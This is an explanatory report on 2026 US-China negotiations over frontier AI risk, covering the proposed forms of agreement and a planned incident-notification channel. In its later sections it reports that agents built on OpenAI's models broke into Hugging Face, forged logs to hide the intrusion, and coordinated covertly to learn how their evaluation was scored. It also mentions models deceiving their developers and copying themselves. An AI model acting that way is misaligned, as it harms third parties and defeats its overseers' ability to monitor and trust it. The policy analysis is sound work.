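# A US-China agreement on the risks of frontier AI, and who could make it for the United States

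## How the two governments came to negotiate about AI

The United States and China are the two leading developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments treat it as a source of economic and military strength. In 2026 they opened official talks on the dangers of AI. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November. They agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a line for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents. They plan to meet again in mid-December at the summit of the Group of 20 (G20) large economies in Miami. As of 4 December 2026, the two governments' publicly known understandings on AI remain short and general.

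Whether the talks can go further depends in part on who can make a promise for the United States. An official whom the president sends to negotiate has authority to speak for the country, but that authority does not include the legal power to bind it, least of all beyond the current presidency. Even a binding promise achieves little if nobody can make the private companies that build and run AI do what it requires. These questions became pressing only in 2026, after an earlier attempt at talks had lapsed.

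### Frontier AI, compute and the companies

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that qualified a year ago may not qualify today. Most are large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from enormous quantities of text and computer code and can then answer questions or write software. Developers also set them up as "agents", which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

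Building such a model takes a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train and run a model. Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model may pose systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (ten million billion billion). A training run at the frontier occupies many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and most of these chips are designed by the American company Nvidia. The expense keeps the number of frontier developers small, and the chips are physical goods that governments can count and restrict. A finished model, by contrast, is a set of computer files, and anyone who obtains them can copy them.

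In a television interview in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the lead American official on relations with China, named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the three leading AI companies. The interview appears in Geopolitechs' newsletter post *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also train large models. In China, the best-known developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, while Huawei makes chips meant to rival Nvidia's. How far the Chinese companies trail is disputed. Trump and Bessent both say the American lead is wide, but *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), an analysis by four Fudan University researchers, puts the gap between each country's best models at only 2.7% in March 2026. The researchers took that number from Stanford's AI Index and from Chatbot Arena, a website where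 visitors vote for the better of two answers. Such votes may be a poor measure of performance on the hardest tasks, and the number predates the models that alarmed American officials that spring.

### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

The two governments first agreed to hold a dialogue on AI in November 2023, when Trump's predecessor, Joe Biden, met Xi at Woodside, near San Francisco. Their delegations held the first round in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

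The two governments left the meeting without a joint statement or a common project. The Americans described the discussion as candid and constructive, and the Chinese used similar words. But the Americans also raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. According to the newsletter Geopolitechs, China wanted the United Nations to have the central role in making international rules, an approach the Americans did not endorse. In the newsletter's judgment, the meeting served mainly to establish a forum for talks.

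Biden and Xi reached a more definite result that November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima, their last meeting while Biden was president. The White House announced that both had affirmed the need to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Geopolitechs calls this the first time the two countries' leaders formally confirmed that AI should not decide on nuclear strikes by itself.

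The Geneva dialogue, which two presidents had founded, lapsed after one of them left office, apparently without either government renouncing it. Trump returned to office in January 2025, and the second round that the two governments had planned did not take place. His administration showed little interest in reviving the dialogue, and most dealings over AI concerned American controls on chip exports. When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, they listed AI among the areas with good prospects for cooperation, according to Fudan University, but no talks on its risks followed that year.

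### What changed in Washington

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos, a model it withheld from public release to keep hackers from exploiting it. Mythos had exposed major weaknesses in software, and banks and other companies hurried to repair their systems. Lawder (2026) reported in the Reuters article *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that the Treasury was working with the eleven largest American banks on the repairs. Officials feared that criminals or terrorists would use the model to disrupt markets and the global financial system.

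Rivals have reason to discuss a danger of this kind because it threatens them both. A criminal group with such a model could attack banks in either country, wherever the model was trained. Neither government could remove the danger alone, because a developer in the other country might build a comparable model and publish it for anyone to download, or someone might steal it. On 6 May The Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were weighing official talks and named three possible subjects. Fudan University summarises these as unexpected failures of frontier models, uncontrolled behaviour by autonomous weapons, and large attacks by non-state groups using openly published models.

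Bessent connected the talks with worry about the new models. In his May interview he described a sudden jump in ability with Mythos, forecast similar jumps at OpenAI and Google, and then announced that the "two A.I. superpowers" would start talking. He also treated the American lead as a condition for the talks. Lawder reported that Bessent doubted there would be any discussion with China if China were ahead.

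Chinese state media and commentators offered a different explanation, which Asia Times (2026) summarised before the September summit. They said Washington had asked for talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July. Bessent had announced the talks two months before the conference, which is evidence against this explanation of how they began. It might still help explain why the administration pursued them through the summer.

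Trump himself only partly changed his mind. After the Beijing summit, Fox News asked him whether the two countries might agree on guardrails, meaning safety limits on AI. He replied that "we want to have some guardrails", but in the same answer he called them hard to propose between competitors.

### From the Beijing summit to September

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. During the visit, Bessent said the two sides would draw up a protocol on best practices, chiefly to keep the most powerful models away from non-state groups. China made the first formal announcement on 19 May, when Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, told reporters that the presidents had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as AFP reported in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The White House had issued a fact sheet on the summit two days earlier, *President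 Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), but it had still not formally announced the dialogue when Geopolitechs wrote about Guo's remarks.

Four months passed before the talks began. In June Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary cybersecurity reviews of frontier models before release. That month his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot AI of copying abilities from an Anthropic model through "distillation", or training one model on the output of another. In July, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and forged logs to hide the break-in. OpenAI and outside researchers described the episode publicly in late August. Mythos had raised fears about what people might do with a powerful model, but in this case the agents themselves were out of control, and a similar event could easily cross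 a border.

Reuters first reported on 21 July that the two governments were planning a dialogue on AI. On 4 September, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported that two people briefed on the plans expected a meeting in the middle of the month, while a Treasury spokesperson said only that the sides "may meet in October". Chinese officials seem to have pressed harder for the talks than US officials did. According to Chen's sources, the Chinese side repeatedly stressed the talks in preparatory meetings and regarded them as a major outcome of the coming summit.

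The sources also described what the Americans wanted to raise. They hoped for cooperation on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, and had suggested asking laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information. They worried about a future Chinese model as capable as Mythos, and they planned to complain about distillation. Chen reported that Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive and co-chair of a dialogue between private American and Chinese experts, had unofficially sounded out Chinese counterparts on the American proposals.

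### New York and Washington

The two sides met in New York on 20 September, three days before Xi arrived for a state visit. Roytburg's Fortune article *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) called this the two countries' first AI dialogue, but it was only the first of Trump's second term. Before the summit, Bessent said the sides had discussed a formal means of communicating about risks. The risks included agents that act outside their instructions and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's Arabic-language report *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026).

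Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the last day, the White House announced the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, or SI Dialogue, in which the two countries would exchange views on the risks and benefits of the technology. The next exchange was due by November. The White House also announced a separate channel for handling AI incidents, and included both results in its summary of the state visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Arab48 noted that the two governments had not publicly settled which events would trigger an alert or which offices would run the channel.

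China's foreign ministry confirmed the main points on 26 September as part of what it called an eight-point consensus. According to Mint, the ministry likewise described a dialogue on risks and benefits, a further round in November and a communication channel for incidents. The two governments published matching outlines within about a day of each other, which they had not done in May. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes the summit as a whole as producing no major breakthrough, though the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Trump remained reluctant to add guardrails because he thought they might cause the United States to lose its lead.

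### The words "super intelligence"

Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human. The dialogue's name follows the Trump administration, which since September 2026 has used "super intelligence", or SI, for what others call AI, including the models already on sale. Trump wrote after the summit that Xi, "like almost everyone else", seemed to like the new name, and the White House announced that the two leaders had agreed to use it.

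In a statement reported by Mint, the Chinese foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to the American position and respects the American wording. But it kept using "artificial intelligence" itself, and China refers simply to an intergovernmental AI dialogue.

Both meanings of "superintelligence" are now in use. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on superintelligence in the researchers' sense and doubted that humanity could keep control of systems a thousand times smarter than people. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared it and called for a ban on artificial superintelligence. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* covers both, and elsewhere uses "SI" for AI in general, as the president does. Bessent has described the subject of the SI Dialogue as including the testing of advanced models before their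 release, so it is not limited to hypothetical machines.

### Shenzhen

He gave that description on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said that the presidents' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the SI Dialogue, and that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing models and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also said the countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the administration tightened its controls on Chinese access to American chips, and Beijing threatened countermeasures.

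Trump and Xi met on 19 November during the APEC summit. According to the Chinese government's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication and coordination against AI safety risks, and for keeping AI under human control at all times. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for what both call a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". In the Chinese account, the plan concerns the relationship as a whole, and AI was one of several subjects Xi raised.

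The American account was mostly spoken. At a press conference in Washington on 20 November, Trump said of super intelligence that "it may be too super", and that he and Xi had agreed on "some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report from the American broadcaster NPR, called this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China. Trump did not say what the guardrails would contain or when the governments would negotiate them. Days earlier, in Shenzhen, he had said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The two positions are compatible if he objects to worldwide rules but would accept a deal between two powers, though this is an inference from his wording.

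Bessent was more specific on CNBC the same day, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Bloomberg's account, published in Mint as *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, is based on that interview. The understanding is broader than the one Biden and Xi announced in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is less firmly established. VOA reported on 24 November that no written statement released after the talks contained it. By contrast, Trump, Xi and Russia's Vladimir Putin put their agreement in Shenzhen to discuss nuclear risks into a published declaration, as Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reported.

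The White House published a fact sheet on the four-day trip to the Philippines and China on 20 November, *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America's Security* (2026). The United States had "yet to publish its own account" of the Shenzhen talks when Bloomberg wrote *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, published in The Straits Times, and it is unclear whether it has done so since. The public evidence from the American side for the "joint guardrails" and the military understanding therefore consists of what Trump and Bessent told reporters.

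It is also unclear whether the exchange due by November took place as a separate meeting, since no public report of one has come to light. Officials may have held one without announcing it, or the governments may have counted the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange, which would be consistent with Bessent's speech. The round may also have been delayed, as the first one was in the summer. The status of the incident channel is similarly unclear. Bessent spoke on 10 November of an agreement to establish it, but nine days later The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described an agreement in principle to explore such a mechanism, with its scope and operation still unclear.

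The G20 summit in Miami would bring Trump and Xi together for the fourth time in 2026. The November reports that mention their meeting give no AI agenda for it, and it is not known whether they will discuss the joint guardrails. At a G20 innovation meeting at the start of September, the United States urged members to avoid creating rules for AI, which is one clue to its approach. China signed the resulting Carolina Principles, which discourage AI-specific regulation, in what Chen called a rare show of alignment. Trade will also take up the presidents' time, because the trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January 2027.

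## What would count as an agreement

In 2026 American officials have said the two presidents "agreed" to hold talks, to change a word and to follow a rule about military decisions. None of these would limit what a company may build. Governments could promise each other a good deal more about AI, or they could do no more than give separate speeches that happen to match.

### Six forms, from weakest to strongest

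The possible forms differ mainly in how far they would restrict a government and the companies under its jurisdiction.

| Form | What each government promises | Legal force | What would count as a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel statements | Nothing to the other; each announces a policy of its own | None | Acting against the announced policy, though the other side would have no claim |
| Exchange of testing practice | To meet and share methods of evaluating models | Usually none | Staying away, or sharing empty or misleading material |
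| Incident notification | To alert the other promptly to events of a defined kind | Binding or not, as the two choose | Keeping silent about an event that fits the definition |
| Agreed prohibitions | Never to do certain named things | Binding or not, as the two choose | Doing one of them or, if the ban covers companies, letting a company do it |
| Limits on training or deployment, with checks | To stay below a stated limit and let the other side confirm it | Usually binding | Exceeding the limit, or obstructing the checks |
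| Treaty with an enforcing body | To keep such rules and accept the decisions of a common institution | Binding | Breaking a rule, or defying the institution |

What states promise each other, whether the promise is legally binding and how it is verified are separate choices. An agreement binds two states in international law if they intend it to, and its title matters little. It need not even be written. In 1933, in a dispute between Denmark and Norway over Greenland, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that an oral assurance by Norway's foreign minister had bound his country. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 is long and detailed, but the 35 states that signed it did so on the understanding that it created no legal obligations. A binding agreement can also lack any means of verification. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, for example, bans a whole class of weapons but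 has no inspectors. The public understandings on AI between the United States and China are at most political commitments, meaning promises that are not legally binding.

How easily anyone could establish a breach depends mostly on definitions. A government cannot clearly break a promise to report "serious" incidents until the two sides have agreed which incidents are serious. A prohibition that bound only government agencies would not cover the private companies that build most frontier models. A numerical limit is easier to apply. If the two governments agreed that nobody would train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP without first telling the other side, an unannounced run above that number would be a breach whether or not the model did any harm.

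An enforcement body would have particular trouble with the United States and China. The Chemical Weapons Convention has such a body in The Hague, which sends inspectors and can bring grave cases to the United Nations Security Council. But both countries can veto the Council's actions, so neither could expect it to punish the other. In practice, the penalty for a violation would probably be that the other side withdrew or retaliated on its own.

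### Lima and Shenzhen

The Lima statement affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In a Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) call this a mutual declaration rather than a formal agreement. Neither country's policy depended on the other accepting a similar restraint. Each thought the policy wise for its own reasons, and their diplomats negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

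On that reading, Lima was a pair of parallel statements. If one country later let a computer decide on a nuclear strike, it would contradict its own stated policy, but the other would have no legal claim against it. The other country might not find out, since neither government agreed to let the other inspect its command systems. The declaration also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so software may still produce the warnings and the list of options on which a president bases that decision.

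The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is less well established than this, because only the American side has described it. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Reuters quoted three descriptions of the understanding from Bessent's CNBC interview: humans should take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

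These are three different rules. The first would bar a drone from choosing between two trucks without a person taking part. The second would restrict the drone only if its attack counted as major. The third concerns only the launch, so machines could run an operation once a person had started it. Bessent was speaking in an interview and may have had a single idea in mind. Still, to hold China to the understanding, the US government would have to decide which of the three China had accepted.

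"Major" could refer to the type of weapon, the target, the likely deaths or the danger of a wider war, and an action can be major by one of these measures but not by another. A cyberattack that shuts down a port may kill nobody and still do more damage than an air strike. A warship's automatic defences may fire at an approaching aircraft within seconds, a small action that could start a war.

"Involved" is just as open to interpretation. A person may pick the target, approve a target that the software has picked, watch with the power to intervene, or only set the rules beforehand. An officer who has five seconds to approve a strike is involved in it but has little control over it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI so that it can decide faster than its opponents. Without clear limits on which decisions stay with people, he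 said, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

The Pentagon has its own standard, Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A memorandum Trump signed on 5 June ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

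The Chinese account does not use the words "major" or "involved". Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relies on Xinhua, reports that Xi called for human control of AI without mentioning military decisions. His wording is broader than Bessent's because it covers civilian AI, and "control" is a stronger requirement than "involvement". But Xinhua presented it as something Xi urged, whereas Bessent described something both leaders had accepted.

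In Shenzhen, Xi was repeating an established Chinese position when he spoke of human control. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) reports on the Chinese account of the Washington summit two months earlier, in which Xi also proposed that the two sides jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. His remarks in Shenzhen are compatible with a new understanding about weapons, but they are weak evidence for one.

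Bessent may have heard politeness or general sympathy in Shenzhen and reported it as agreement. The White House had also claimed agreement on the term "super intelligence", but Beijing said it "respects" Trump's choice, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

Trump made modest claims for the wider "joint guardrails". He told NBC that he and Xi both thought some minimal safety mechanisms would be a good thing. Asked what a minimum would involve, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, which credits Reuters. The same report describes a joint written declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin issued in Shenzhen that day. Its four listed subjects were strategic stability, international security, oil supplies and reform of the United Nations,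 and did not include AI.

More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. Beijing has not publicly denied the understanding, and China may well hold the same view. But the only public evidence is an American report that the two sides share an opinion. If Beijing confirmed the report, the understanding would have the same standing as the one reached in Lima. It would still need definitions before anyone could say that a particular act had broken it.

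### What the talks should aim for

Specialists disagree about whether either country's restraint should depend on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander say it should not. They want government experts from both countries to meet regularly and compare how they find and reduce a short list of dangers: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors by unreliable models that could cripple critical infrastructure. The experts would compare ways of testing a model before release, including "red teaming", in which testers try to make it misbehave. They would also discuss how to keep a model inside a secure environment. The two countries would not trade concessions. MacCarthy and Schonander take the idea from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who calls it "parallel" discussion and action.

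Their main reason is that the two governments trust each other too little to bargain. Exchanging methods requires less trust and might build some. They cite as a warning the 2024 Geneva meeting, where the United States sent mostly technical experts, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted to politics and trade. They would also keep export controls off the agenda, along with any American pressure on China to stop publishing its models. China would see such pressure as an attempt to hold back its industry in the name of safety.

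They would also leave out Chinese access to American models, which limits what the two sides could test together. Anthropic gave no Chinese institution access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, its scheme for helping organisations repair their software. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a request from a Chinese think tank. American testers could explain how they had examined such a model, but Chinese testers could not repeat the tests.

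Parallel action works well for measures a country would want anyway. A bank, for example, gains by repairing its software whatever foreign banks do. The approach is weaker where caution is expensive. A company that holds back a profitable model for three months of tests may lose customers to a foreign rival that does not wait, and its government may then prefer not to ask for the delay. Only a mutual promise addresses that problem, but MacCarthy and Schonander exclude mutual promises from the talks, ruling out a binding treaty and "even shared norms". Yet they offer Lima as a model, and what the presidents affirmed there seems to have been a shared norm.

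The talks may also be hard to separate from trade. In November United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the two sides had confirmed a further round for 27 November and were preparing it within their economic and trade consultations. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead those consultations, also chaired the September meeting on AI, so the same officials would be handling both AI and any dispute over chips or tariffs.

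Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, agrees that arms control is not on offer, but he thinks the dialogue could become a "crisis management mechanism". He proposes that the governments notify each other of incidents and agree on red lines, meaning acts that neither would tolerate. His list of subjects for red lines, as quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, covers cyber operations that use AI, biosecurity, military escalation by autonomous systems, the theft of models, and use by third parties or non-state groups. MacCarthy and Schonander replied in July that his proposal went beyond what anyone could reasonably hope for in the next phase, and that red lines might come only after confidence had grown gradually.

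Events have since moved part of the way towards Triolo's position. Ten weeks after that reply, the White House announced the incident channel. Bessent said future discussions could cover protocols for responding to AI agents that nobody can control and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. But the two governments have published no red lines, and some of Triolo's subjects would be much harder to agree on than others. Both governments want to keep dangerous models away from criminals. Model theft would be harder because American officials already accuse Chinese companies of copying, so the governments would first argue over whether the line had already been crossed.

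Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, goes further. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as seeking agreements that would probably place "some constraints on China's development of AI", with "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities" in return. He also wants tighter export controls to keep the US lead as large as possible, and argues that these would not preclude cooperation on safety. His plan addresses a problem that parallel action avoids, because each side would accept constraints on condition that the other did too. Its weakness is that Beijing would have to accept limits proposed by a government that was also trying to keep it behind, and could reasonably suspect that both policies had the same purpose.

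Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, suggests that the two governments agree on a scale of AI risk levels and a response to each. For instance, the response might be to warn the other side if a model could find unknown flaws in widely used software, and to shut the model down if it began copying itself to outside computers. The scale would require what researchers Christina Knight and Scott Singer have called "a shared understanding of risk", which MacCarthy and Schonander also endorse. Technical experts could draft it without committing either government to anything. It would become a commitment only when the governments accepted the responses attached to it.

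The most demanding proposal would halt the race to build superintelligence. In 2025 the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, published a draft called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The team fears that people would lose control of a superintelligence, whichever country built it, and that this could end in human extinction. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing power used in training, track AI chips, and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. People could keep using present-day AI.

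MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, think the lack of trust between the US and China rules out ambitious promises for now. MIRI's team starts from the same lack of trust but would rely on verification instead, which would have to be more intrusive than in any other proposal here. Its case is strong if superintelligence is both near and as dangerous as the team believes, because exchanging test methods would not stop a race towards it. If either belief is wrong, the world would give up large benefits for little gain. Developers also keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computing power, so a cap on computing power that is safe today might not stay safe. The team acknowledges this, and also that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

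### Whether two countries are enough

One reason to start with the United States and China is that they have most of the computing power used for large-scale AI. An independent scientific panel set up by the United Nations reported in July that the United States holds about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to Tanner and colleagues. A rule that both countries enforced at home would therefore cover about 90% of that capacity. Two governments can also agree on definitions more quickly than all 193 members of the United Nations.

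Larger groups have so far produced little that resembles a limit on AI. All 193 UN member states took part in the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. In the consultations beforehand, governments ranked help in building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The scientific panel's chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise its evidence. The General Assembly has authorised only one more session of the dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

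China is also building an institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai this July. (The Chinese commentary that mentioned 28 partners probably left out China itself.) Tanner and colleagues summarise an anonymous discussion among policy specialists, in which speakers noted that the organisation had no Western members and few African ones. They thought it was more for show than a source of clear commitments. These were unnamed participants' impressions within a week of the signing, so they are weak evidence of what the organisation may become.

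Neither the G7 nor Pax Silica gives the United States a place to negotiate with China. China does not belong to the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies. G7 leaders discussed sharing information about AI incidents at Évian in June, with executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies among the guests. The United States leads Pax Silica, a non-binding partnership of 24 signatories to secure the supply of chips and minerals. Some participants in the same discussion feared that Pax Silica and the Shanghai organisation together would harden the division into two camps.

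The two governments also disagree about how bilateral rules should relate to global ones. Three days after the September summit, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for global AI and, in the same answer, asked for a central UN role, Yeni Şafak reported. Trump rejects global regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A bilateral understanding suits both governments for now. If China later tried to bring its terms to the UN, the United States might object even to rules it already followed.

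How long an agreement between only two countries would be enough depends on its form. Two are clearly enough for an exchange of testing methods. MacCarthy and Schonander imagine that such an exchange could later grow into a wider network of specialist officials, provided that the network made no regulations. Incident notification would work between two countries as long as the incident began in one of them, but it would not cover an AI agent that escaped from a laboratory in France or a server in Singapore.

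Prohibitions and limits would need other countries' cooperation sooner. Almost all Chinese models are open, so a company elsewhere can download one and alter it without asking its developer. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, which is why the US Commerce Department moved in November to restrict remote access to advanced chips. A cap that applied only in the United States and China would give developers a reason to train elsewhere. The two governments would then have to persuade or press the host countries to apply it too.

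Progress at the UN may in turn depend on the United States and China. The specialists whom Tanner and colleagues heard in July doubted that the General Assembly would achieve anything substantial unless the two countries first cooperated on particular problems, such as responding to incidents with openly published models and reporting AI risks to the financial system. Both tasks are narrow enough for two governments to begin without waiting for a global institution.

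## How an AI incident channel would work

In September the United States and China agreed to set up an AI incident channel. In their Project Syndicate commentary *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin call it the most concrete result of the Washington summit. The published text is a single sentence. In the White House version, the countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese version differs mainly in keeping the term AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

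At the New York talks, Bessent proposed that each government tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to be national security events (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Each would warn the other about its own country's models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). But as of 17 November, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

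### From a company to a foreign government

A warning about frontier AI would usually start in a private company, because companies run the models and hold the records of what they did. To reach the other government, it would have to pass through six steps:

1. The company tells its own government about the incident, because the law obliges it to.
2. An office with technical staff works out what happened and how serious it is.
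3. Officials compare the incident with a threshold that both countries have accepted, and decide whether to tell the other side.
4. They send a message to a named contact who is on duty day and night.
5. The message contains what the two sides have agreed to disclose.
6. The other side confirms receipt, asks questions and explains what it is doing in response.

In the United States, the chain is already weak at the reporting stage. Lee and Hedlin write that no federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Two bills on the subject, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. In September, six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to finding and fixing safety problems but does not require them to notify a regulator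 and sets no deadline. The administration's Super Intelligence Force is drafting procedures for reporting hacks and other AI incidents. The force is not a regulator, so someone else would have to turn its recommendations into rules.

State law fills part of the gap. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority. The law defines an incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model, or theft of its files, counts only if someone dies or is hurt. The definition also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars in damage, and cases where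 a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The state office may pass reports to the federal government but does not have to. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline.

China has much shorter deadlines, but its regulators wrote them with cyberattacks in mind. Under national measures in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report a sizeable cybersecurity incident within one hour, and most other network operators within four. The rules clearly apply to a hospital or utility that suffers a break-in, but less clearly to an AI company whose agent misbehaves on someone else's network. China's 2023 rules on generative AI address a different problem, requiring companies to report illegal content they discover. In September the government published its AI Safety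 Governance Framework 3.0, which discusses whether AI could exceed human control. Mint's *AI race* describes it as a policy document, and it creates no duty to report.

Neither country has an office clearly responsible for judging such reports. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models but has no regulatory power. Lee and Hedlin use its newer name, CAISSI, in which "superintelligence" replaces "AI". They put its annual budget at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. In China, several ministries and the Cyberspace Administration, the main internet regulator, oversee AI together. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian version of the same commentary, adds that many of China's best specialists work in private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's most advanced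 models or its internal logs. Xiao (2026), deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, sees a similar gap in both countries in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Officials have the authority, but much of the expertise is in companies, universities and specialist groups.

The threshold would have to exclude many incidents. The British organisation CLTR recorded 306 cases of AI acting out of control in July 2026 alone, or about ten a day, according to the Chinese commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (Huxiu, 2026). Officials who received that many messages would soon stop reading them carefully.

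Specialists interviewed by VOA expect different thresholds for using the channel. Paul Triolo thinks the likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce more warnings and earlier ones, though many would be about trivial break-ins, while some warnings under Chan's would come only after the damage was done.

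The two governments have also not settled who would decide whether an incident had crossed the threshold. Huxiu reports that Beijing insists on reciprocity, so that Washington cannot define a serious threat by itself. Bessent led the American side of the talks, but as of late September no Chinese office had publicly taken charge of the line. The governments have not published rules on what a message should contain or how soon the recipient should reply.

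### If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese hospital

The July break-in at Hugging Face showed how long a company can take to recognise what its own agents have done. The agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. Those that later attacked Hugging Face apparently did so mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

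The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Xiao notes that an open Chinese model made by Z.ai helped to contain the agents.

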